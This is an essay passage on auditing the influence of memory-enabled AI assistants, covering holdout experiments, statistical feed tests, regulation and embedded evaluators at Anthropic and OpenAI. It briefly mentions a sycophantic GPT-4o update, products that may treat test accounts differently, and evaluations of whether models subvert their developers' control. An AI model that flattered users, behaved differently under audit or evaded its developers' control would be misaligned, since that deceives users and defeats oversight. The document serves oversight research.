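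Recording who introduced each point in a conversation would help separate the user's choices from the assistant's. If someone asks for arguments for a tax cut, a one-sided answer reflects the request. If they ask only what it would cost and the assistant adds praise for it, the slant comes from the assistant.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adapted when a viewer's interests changed. Bots that had watched 30 far-right videos switched to watching videos from a centrist person's history. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist viewer. Homepage recommendations adapted more slowly, especially for bots that had first watched 120 far-right videos.

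This test would suit an assistant well. An auditor could use an account to discuss one side of politics for a month, switch to neutral subjects, and count the conversations until the assistant's answers match those it gives an account with only the neutral history. An assistant might not forget gradually, though, because a stored note can remain unchanged until the software revises it.

### Twitter's long-running control group

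When Twitter introduced its personalized feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological one. Four years later, this holdout made it possible to study whether the algorithm favoured one side of politics. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared these users with a sample of 4% who had the personalized feed. They examined posts from 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and calculated

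amplification = (share of personalized users reached / share of holdout users reached − 1) × 100%

If a party's posts reached 3% of users with the personalized feed and 1% of those without it, the amplification would be 200%. In six of the seven countries, the algorithm amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

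When the researchers looked at individual politicians instead of parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. This can happen because a party's reach includes each user only once. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and on the chronological feed both politicians in a party reach the same 10 people. The algorithm then doubles every politician's audience to 20. In one party, the two audiences still overlap completely, so the party reaches 20 people and its amplification is 100%. In the other, the audiences no longer overlap at all, so the party reaches 40 people and its amplification is 300%.

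For assistants, the corresponding choice is between the average answer and the number of people who ever encounter a claim.

The holdout was valuable because researchers did not have to choose their questions in advance. Long after creating the control group, Twitter could still count who had seen which posts. A provider that withheld memory from a random group of new users from the start could likewise investigate concerns that arose later, if it still had the chats. But Anthropic, for one, keeps ordinary chats only for a limited period, and a saved sycophancy score could not be used to measure political slant. The provider would therefore need some users' permission to keep their chats for longer.

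Huszár and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their experiment. People in the holdout still saw posts that others had shared because of the algorithm, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve the algorithm, so the experiment had changed the algorithm being tested. A provider could avoid the second problem by using one holdout for product development and another for audits.

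The first problem should be smaller for assistants, since users do not normally see each other's chats. Individual-level experiments on social platforms also miss how an algorithm changes what people post, a limitation that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out in the Facebook and Instagram experiments. An assistant writes its own answers, so it does not reward other users for what they post, although training on users' ratings can still carry effects from one group to another.

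Choosing what the holdout group receives is harder in an audit of an assistant than in an audit of a feed. Twitter could keep its holdout group on a chronological feed for years. Assistants have no equivalent, and a provider can hardly keep people on a 2026 model until 2030. Giving the holdout group the current model without memory is practical, but comparing them with other users would measure only the effect of memory.

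*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* describes how outsiders measured amplification on Twitter without the holdout. A browser extension recorded the posts participants saw. For each participant, the researchers compared the share of posts displayed from a group of followed accounts with the share displayed from all followed accounts. If Twitter showed someone 10% of the posts from all the accounts they followed, but 15% of the posts from the conservative politicians among them, it amplified those politicians by 50%. The researchers could calculate this because the posts already existed. An assistant writes each answer anew, so there is no public list of the answers it could have given.

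### A formal test of whether two feeds differ

Twitter's holdout was useful for estimating averages, but an auditor may need to decide whether a platform complies with a rule. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose a test that compares each user's feed with a baseline feed, such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The rule is that the platform's feed should not lead a reader to noticeably different conclusions than the baseline would. The auditor needs only black-box access, which lets them submit a user's data and see the resulting feeds but not how the algorithm works.

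The test has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses a set of users, who can be invented, and a mathematical description of the content, such as the share of posts that favour a policy.
2. For each user, the platform produces a filtered feed and a baseline feed with the same number of posts, m.
3. The auditor shuffles the two feeds so that neither has a label.
4. The auditor estimates the chosen features of the content from each feed.
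5. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would plausibly allow for any user, the platform fails.

Suppose the only feature is the share of posts that favour a tax cut, and the estimates from the two feeds are θ₁ and θ₂. The platform fails if

(θ₁ − θ₂)² / (θ(1 − θ)) > 2c / m

when θ is either θ₁ or θ₂. The number c depends on the false-alarm rate the auditor accepts. For a rate of 5% with one user, it is 3.84. With more users, the auditor has to accept a lower rate for each, as with tests of many subgroups. The table applies the formula to three cases.

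| Baseline feed | Filtered feed | Posts per feed | Larger left side | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% favour the tax cut | 64% | 50 | 0.085 | 0.154 | Pass |
| 50% | 64% | 200 | 0.085 | 0.038 | Fail |
| 2% | 16% | 50 | 1.00 | 0.154 | Fail |

The gap is 14 percentage points in every case. In the first case, 50 posts are too few to tell the feeds apart confidently, but 200 are enough. In the third, the baseline is so one-sided that the same gap is easy to detect. A platform can therefore filter more freely if both feeds are varied, and Cen and colleagues argue that this gives it a reason to show diverse content. The formula becomes exact only as feeds grow long, so the results for 50 posts are approximate.

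The auditor never observes what readers think or do. Cen and colleagues argue that a feed can affect a reader's decisions only through what it contains, so if even a very good statistical test cannot distinguish two feeds, nobody could tell from a reader's later choices, on any subject, which feed the reader saw. They call this property decision robustness.

A platform can fail the test without having influenced anyone, since readers may ignore what they see. The test compares only the features in the auditor's description, so if that description covers political slant but not emotion, a feed much more frightening than the baseline could pass. The test also doesn't assess the baseline itself, so a user who follows conspiracy theorists may continue to see conspiracy theories.

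Another weakness is that a feed may pass every daily test but fail over a week, because small differences can build up as a person reads more posts. Huleihel and Refael (2024), in *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, add that a platform could behave well only when it expects a test. Their test follows feeds over time and averages the effect over users, whereas Cen and colleagues' test protects even a hypothetical, extremely gullible reader. Averaging avoids failing a platform because of an unrealistic reader, but it could hide harm to a minority of users.

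For an assistant, the auditor could replace the two feeds with two sets of repeated answers to the same question, one with memory on and one with memory off. The mathematics assumes that the items in a feed are independent, which is doubtful when an algorithm arranges them together. Answers from separate new chats fit this assumption better, provided that the assistant does not store anything between chats, because they are then close to independent.

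The auditor would have to choose m, the number of answers in each condition, carefully, because an assistant can produce any number of answers. With 10,000 in each condition, a provider would fail the test over a difference too small for any user to notice. A better choice for m is the number of answers a person would read, which is about 100 a year for someone who asks about politics twice a week.

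The baseline also means something different for an assistant. A chronological feed partly reflects users' choices about which accounts to follow, but users don't choose what an assistant says with memory off, and those answers may have a slant of their own. Users also want many of the differences from this baseline. A vegetarian should get different restaurant suggestions with memory on, but a test that covered food would count this against the provider.

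An earlier version of the test avoids both problems because it needs no baseline feed. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) compares the content a platform shows to two users who differ only in a trait that should not matter. One of its examples is a rule that left-leaning and right-leaning users should see similar articles with medical advice on COVID-19. An auditor could give two assistant accounts the same memories except for the user's party, ask both about vaccine safety many times, and apply the same formula to the share of answers that recommend the vaccine. The auditor would have to run this test through the consumer assistant, not the API.

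## What regulators can ask for now, and what they could reasonably demand

Outsiders can run some of these tests without a provider's help, but the most informative ones require the provider's logs or its control over which users get the memory feature. So far, providers have shared these only voluntarily. As of December 2026, none of the main laws on AI assistants in the European Union, the United States or China requires a provider to measure how its product changes users' beliefs, but several let regulators or users demand relevant evidence.

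### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

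OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the DSA. It will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and to users' mental well-being, and pay for a yearly independent audit. Article 34 also requires a risk assessment before the launch of any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks, which could well include a new memory system. The first platforms under the DSA published their audits about 15 months after their duties began, so OpenAI's first audit may not appear until spring 2028.

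It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million EU users counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function, while most people know ChatGPT as a chatbot that may never search the web. They think the chatbot could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Even if the duties covered only search, they would apply to some personalization, because ChatGPT may use details it remembers about a user to word a web search.

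Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. They can collect whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but this is little help with personalized answers, which only the account holder sees. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the second route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

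The Commission's 2025 rules on such requests give examples of data researchers might ask for, including the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives random groups of users different versions of a product. If OpenAI tested its memory system this way before launch, vetted researchers could ask for the results. But they can request only existing data, so they cannot make OpenAI survey its users or withhold memory from a random group. The Commission has more leverage, since Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms among the ways to reduce a risk.

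### The AI Act and the GDPR

The EU's AI Act covers influence on a single user. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A fear of needles that an assistant has stored about a user is not one of these vulnerabilities, so exploiting it could break only the first ban.

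Applying the words "would not otherwise have taken" requires comparing Y(1) with Y(0), and nobody can observe both for the same person. A regulator could use a randomized trial to show that an assistant changed decisions in a group, but would struggle to prove that it changed a particular complainant's decision. The ban does not cover a change of belief that leads to no decision.

The Act also regulates general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for providers of these models, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks they should assess and mentions personalized targeting. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to test these models itself, order changes, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

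These duties apply to the model, and testing the model alone would miss the effects of memory. But where one company provides both the model and the assistant, the Act also gives the EU's AI Office powers to supervise the assistant, so the Office could insist on testing the assistant with memory on.

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles users to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. Article 20 entitles them to receive the data they provided in a machine-readable form and move it to another service. European regulators interpret Article 20 as excluding what a company has inferred, so users can transfer their messages, but a note that a user seems anxious about money may be available only through an Article 15 request. Zaman and Hoque noted that ChatGPT's ordinary export seems to have stopped including memory entries. European users could still ask for them under Article 15.

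Data donation depends on these rights, which the Commission proposed limiting in November 2025. Under the proposal, companies could refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider could try to apply such a rule to volunteers who request their records for a study. A copy of someone's chats and memories also shows only what they were exposed to, not whether it influenced them.

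### Companion chatbots in the United States, China and Canada

American states have concentrated on chatbots that act as friends or partners. New York's law, in force since November 2025, treats a system as an AI companion only if it retains information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction, asks unprompted questions about emotions, and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must regularly remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds protections for minors. From July 2027, it will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

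These laws apply to individual users in distress, and memory helps determine which products they cover. Neither law requires a comparison with a baseline. A rise in crisis referrals could mean that a chatbot is harming more people, that it has become better at recognizing distress, or that more distressed people have started using it.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can use them to obtain unpublished experiments, including any on chatbot memory. But a company that has never run such an experiment can comply by describing what it does have.

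China's rules on human-like AI services began as a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. The draft required providers to watch each user for extreme emotions and signs of dependence, intervene when they found them, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Of all these legal approaches, this one accounts most fully for differences between users. It also requires the most surveillance, because the provider has to judge every user's emotional state.

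In June 2026, Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, the first Canadian bill with direct safety duties for AI chatbots. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four consumer chatbots against the harms the bill addresses and found that about a third of their attempts to get harmful content succeeded. The API was more permissive than the products built on it. They think the bill is probably right to regulate the deployed system, because Canada has little control over models that companies train abroad. The deployed system is also the right target for personalization, because it includes the memory.

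### Three demands that are feasible now

The table compares seven demands that would fill gaps in these laws.

| Demand | What it would reveal | Cost to the provider | Privacy risk | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-off switch, with a record of what stays on | Which stored information reached an answer | Some engineering | Low if only the user sees the record | Anyone with a test account |
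| Notice of model and memory changes | When earlier results may no longer apply | Very low | None | Outsiders who repeat the same questions |
| Legal protection for field audits | What real users see | Very low | Details about volunteers and people they know | Other researchers who repeat the audit |
| Test accounts with synthetic memories | Which memory changes an answer | Moderate | Very low, since the users are invented | Researchers who run field audits |
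| Fixed statistics by subgroup | How answers differ between kinds of user | Moderate | Higher for small groups | Outside assessors |
| Standing holdout with published results | How memory changes beliefs over time | High | High, because it links chats to surveys | Outside assessors |
| Assessors inside the company | Whether the provider tested and reported honestly | High | Depends on their access | The regulator |

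The first three need no new science. All three leading assistants already have a switch that turns memory off, but users and auditors can't tell exactly what stays on besides details such as the user's name. Sampson and Bogen describe a less visible possibility called user modelling, in which software compresses a person's behaviour into a long list of numbers. It can be hard to work out which traits the numbers capture, let alone show them to the user.

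In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) asked ChatGPT what it knew about her personal life, and the answer did not fully match its list of saved memories. Companies have since made memory more visible, but their displays may still be incomplete. A regulator could require a complete record, for each answer, of the information about the user that the software gave the model. The user could then decide whether to donate the record to an audit.

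An auditor can check the switch by planting an unusual fact in a new account, turning memory off and asking questions that would bring the fact out. A second account without the fact serves as a control. If the fact never appears in n independent attempts, the highest leak rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 300 attempts, p is about 1%. The test requires few resources, but it can miss a leak that affects the tone of an answer without revealing the fact.

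Joshi also wants finer control, so that users could let an assistant recall health conversations only when they ask for health advice. Auditors could use the same control to turn off just the political notes in an account. This would show whether those notes cause a slant in the assistant's answers, or whether details about the user's job and hobbies are enough to cause one.

A provider would give notice of changes by publishing a dated log of updates to its models, system prompts, memory software and default settings. Steel and colleagues found that one Gemini update left the overall failure rate about the same while some harms rose and others fell. An auditor who knew the date of an update could repeat the tests for each harm. Advance notice would be more useful still, because researchers need to survey people before a launch to measure its effect. Two weeks might be enough for ordinary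 updates. Urgent safety fixes should go ahead immediately, with notice afterwards, because a required wait would have kept the flattering GPT-4o update in use for longer.

Field audits need protection because a provider can end one by closing the participants' accounts. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension collected political ads from volunteers. A law could stop providers from suspending or suing people who take part in an audit, as long as the volunteers have consented, the researchers store the data safely and the software does not overload the service.

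Some of the people in the data will not have consented. If a volunteer has connected their email, for example, the assistant may quote a friend's message. Researchers should turn off connected apps unless the audit is about those apps. The regulator can register audits in advance to keep criminals from posing as researchers. But it should not tell the provider which accounts are taking part, since the provider could then treat those accounts differently.

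### Demands that need a trial first

A proper test account would let an auditor load an invented person's memories into the real product and ask it questions, without the weeks of automated chatting that *FORGETMENOT* required. Auditors can already do a crude version of this with the import features of Claude and Gemini, but they still face message limits and risk losing an account that doesn't belong to a real person.

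Auditors need to test whether official test accounts behave like ordinary ones. A provider could recognize test accounts and answer them more carefully, or imported memories could affect answers differently from memories the product wrote itself. To find out, an auditor could load memories donated by volunteers into test accounts and compare the answers with those from the volunteers' own accounts, asking each question repeatedly to measure how much answers vary by chance. Even if the answers matched well, auditors would have to repeat the comparison after major updates.

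A fixed set of statistics would show, for example, how often answers are sycophantic for users with few, some and many stored notes. Letting outsiders ask new questions each time takes a lot of work. Anthropic found its pilot with outside researchers slow and resource-intensive, largely because every dataset went through a privacy review. If the questions and format stayed the same, one thorough review could cover many reports. A trial is still necessary because nobody knows how many false alarms the classifiers raise on rare problems, and the error rate may differ between subgroups.

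Choosing the subgroups is also difficult. The people most at risk may be those who are ill, lonely or in debt, and a provider that labelled its users this way would create the data that privacy law is meant to limit. It is safer to publish routine figures by subject, length of use and how much the assistant remembers about the user, and to study vulnerable groups through a panel of volunteers.

Only a holdout would measure influence. In the earlier calculation, detecting an effect of 0.017 SD requires about 11,000 respondents per group with good baseline surveys. If one user in ten answers the surveys, the holdout needs 110,000 people, or about one in 1,450 of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU.

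One provider could run a six-month trial before a regulator required the study of others. The trial would show whether people answer the surveys, whether those without memory (the holdout) drop out faster than the rest, and how many of them turn memory back on. If 30% of the holdout did so, the measured difference between the groups would fall to 70% of the true effect, and the study would need about twice as many people (1 / 0.7² = 2.04). The published results should report the estimates for every question chosen in advance, including those where the study found no effect.

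### Assessors inside the companies

A regulator that relies on a provider's own statistics or holdout needs someone to check that the company did this work as promised. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. The two companies have since carried out these promises quite differently.

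Anthropic began hosting independent evaluators on October 15, starting with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable when some information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, since evaluators can see that information and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

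METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a November report on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, shows what this means in practice. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

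On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in the largest of OpenAI's training runs that reward models for good results.

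Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its terms in the most detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation, among other things. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce accepts no payment and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

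Transluce says that this is not comparable to employee-like access. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

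Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction would be especially awkward in a study of influence. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company once tested memory on a random group and shelved the results. If OpenAI declined to confirm this, the assessor could report the refusal, but perhaps not what it concerned.

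None of these arrangements covers what personalized assistants do to users. Transluce's comes closest, but OpenAI's manipulation tests examine models, and a model can pass them while memory makes the finished product more agreeable. An assessor of influence would need access to the memory software, the list of past experiments on users and the system that assigns people to groups. Without reading anyone's chats, they would confirm that the assignment was random, that nobody reworded the questions, and that the product did not change unannounced, as Facebook's feed did during Meta's election study.

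*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that voluntary assessors cannot restrain a company at all. METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has also disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, under which they would generally have a conflict of interest if they had dated or lived with the people they audit.

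The objection about authority is convincing, and a law could answer it by giving assessors a right of access that the company cannot withdraw. Regulators could also choose the assessors and pay them from a levy on large providers. But a law would not increase the number of qualified assessors, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on decisions.

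Attackers may also target assessors. METR (2026) reported two incidents from earlier in the year, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's systems for internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organization with access to millions of people's conversations would be a more attractive target, which is another reason to give assessors the experiment's records and totals but not the chats.

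### Trade secrets, free speech and small firms

Providers can reasonably argue that how an assistant selects memories is valuable, and that publishing it would help competitors and people who want to manipulate the product. METR's heavily redacted report suggests that Anthropic takes this concern seriously. But the public needs much less detail about influence than about AI research. A provider can report that memory moved confidence in vaccines by 0.02 SD without explaining how the memory works. Similarly, the DSA already requires a company that objects to a researcher's data request on grounds of trade secrets to propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the purpose.

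Free speech is a harder problem in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected expression, but it did not decide whether this protection covers algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. An assistant generates text, so a company could argue that limiting its assistant's influence restricts the company's own speech. Even a disclosure requirement can be unconstitutional. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism.

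None of the seven demands dictates what an assistant says, and American courts are more tolerant of rules that require companies to disclose plain facts, such as the date of an update. The share of "sycophantic" answers depends on a contested definition, and a company required to report it could object that the state is forcing it to criticize itself. American regulators would therefore have the strongest legal case for requiring the memory switch, notice of changes and protection for volunteers.

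Holdouts are much harder for small providers than for large ones. A holdout of 110,000 people is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but it would be 55% of the users of a company with 200,000, and the company would need another 110,000 for comparison. Applying the same rule to every provider would therefore protect the largest ones from competition. Regulators could require holdouts and assessors only for services above the DSA's threshold of 45 million users, and ask smaller ones only for the switch and the log of changes. But a small companion app may harm its users more than a large general assistant does. For such an app, a field audit with a few hundred volunteers is better than a holdout designed to find tiny effects.

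### Fairness to the holdout, and who defines a harmful belief

A holdout denies some users a feature that may help them. Someone with a chronic illness might rely on an assistant to remember their medication, and losing the assistant's memory for a year could harm them. It also seems unfair to charge a person for a product and then secretly remove a feature they would have chosen. The usual reply is that nobody knows whether memory does more good than harm, and that companies routinely withhold features from random users to find out what sells. That reply justifies running the experiment, but it doesn't justify hiding it from users.

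A fair holdout would recruit people who agree to have their memory setting assigned at random, pay them or give them a free subscription, and let them leave at any time. It would exclude people who depend on the assistant's memory for their health or because of a disability. The auditor would also agree in advance to stop early if either group did clearly worse. These safeguards are worth having even though they make participants less typical of all users.

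The most serious objection is that a government could abuse these audits. To call a change in belief harmful, someone has to decide what people ought to believe, and a government with that power could use it against its opponents. The Chinese draft on human-like AI services, for example, would protect users from emotional manipulation but also require training data to conform to "core socialist values". A government could also learn from subgroup statistics which messages persuade which voters.

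Regulators can reduce this danger by requiring providers to publish the size and direction of an effect without setting a permitted value. People from opposing parties could choose the political questions together, before any results exist. Penalties would apply to false reporting, secret changes and conduct that is already illegal, such as deception that causes significant harm. For factual questions with a well-established answer, an audit could report whether users became more accurate. On tax or abortion, it would report how users' opinions moved and leave the public to judge the change. A government can still threaten a company over a published number, but the public would be able to see from the same number if a company had quietly adjusted its assistant to please the government.

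### Why nobody can certify that an assistant has no influence

Regulators could not reasonably demand a certificate that an assistant does not influence its users, because no study could support one. A result of "no significant effect" may only mean that the trial was too small to detect an effect, and an assistant that taught its users anything would have influenced them.

A provider can at best show that an average effect is smaller than some limit Δ, set in advance. If memory truly has no average effect, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of showing this is

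people per group = 2 × (1.64 + 1.28)² × (1 − R²) / Δ²

R² means the same as in the formula for detecting an effect. The other figures differ because the trial has to rule out effects beyond the limit in either direction.

| Limit (Δ) | People per group, no baseline survey | People per group, R² = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,710 | 360 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,850 | 1,440 |
| 0.02 SD | 42,800 | 9,000 |
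| 0.01 SD | 171,000 | 36,000 |

A large provider could reach these numbers, but each applies to only one belief. If a certificate covered 50 unrelated beliefs, a harmless assistant with an 80% chance of passing each test would have only about a one in 70,000 chance (0.8⁵⁰) of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all 50 to 80% would take about 2.4 times as many people. No list of 50 would include everything people discuss with an assistant, and a major update could make the result obsolete.

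The average effect can also be within the limit when some users are seriously harmed. The assistant in the earlier example seriously harmed 2% of its users, but its mean effect was close to zero, so it would satisfy every limit in the table. A provider could honestly make a much narrower claim, for instance that among users who answered the surveys, having memory on rather than off changed average confidence in a particular vaccine by less than 0.05 SD over 12 months.
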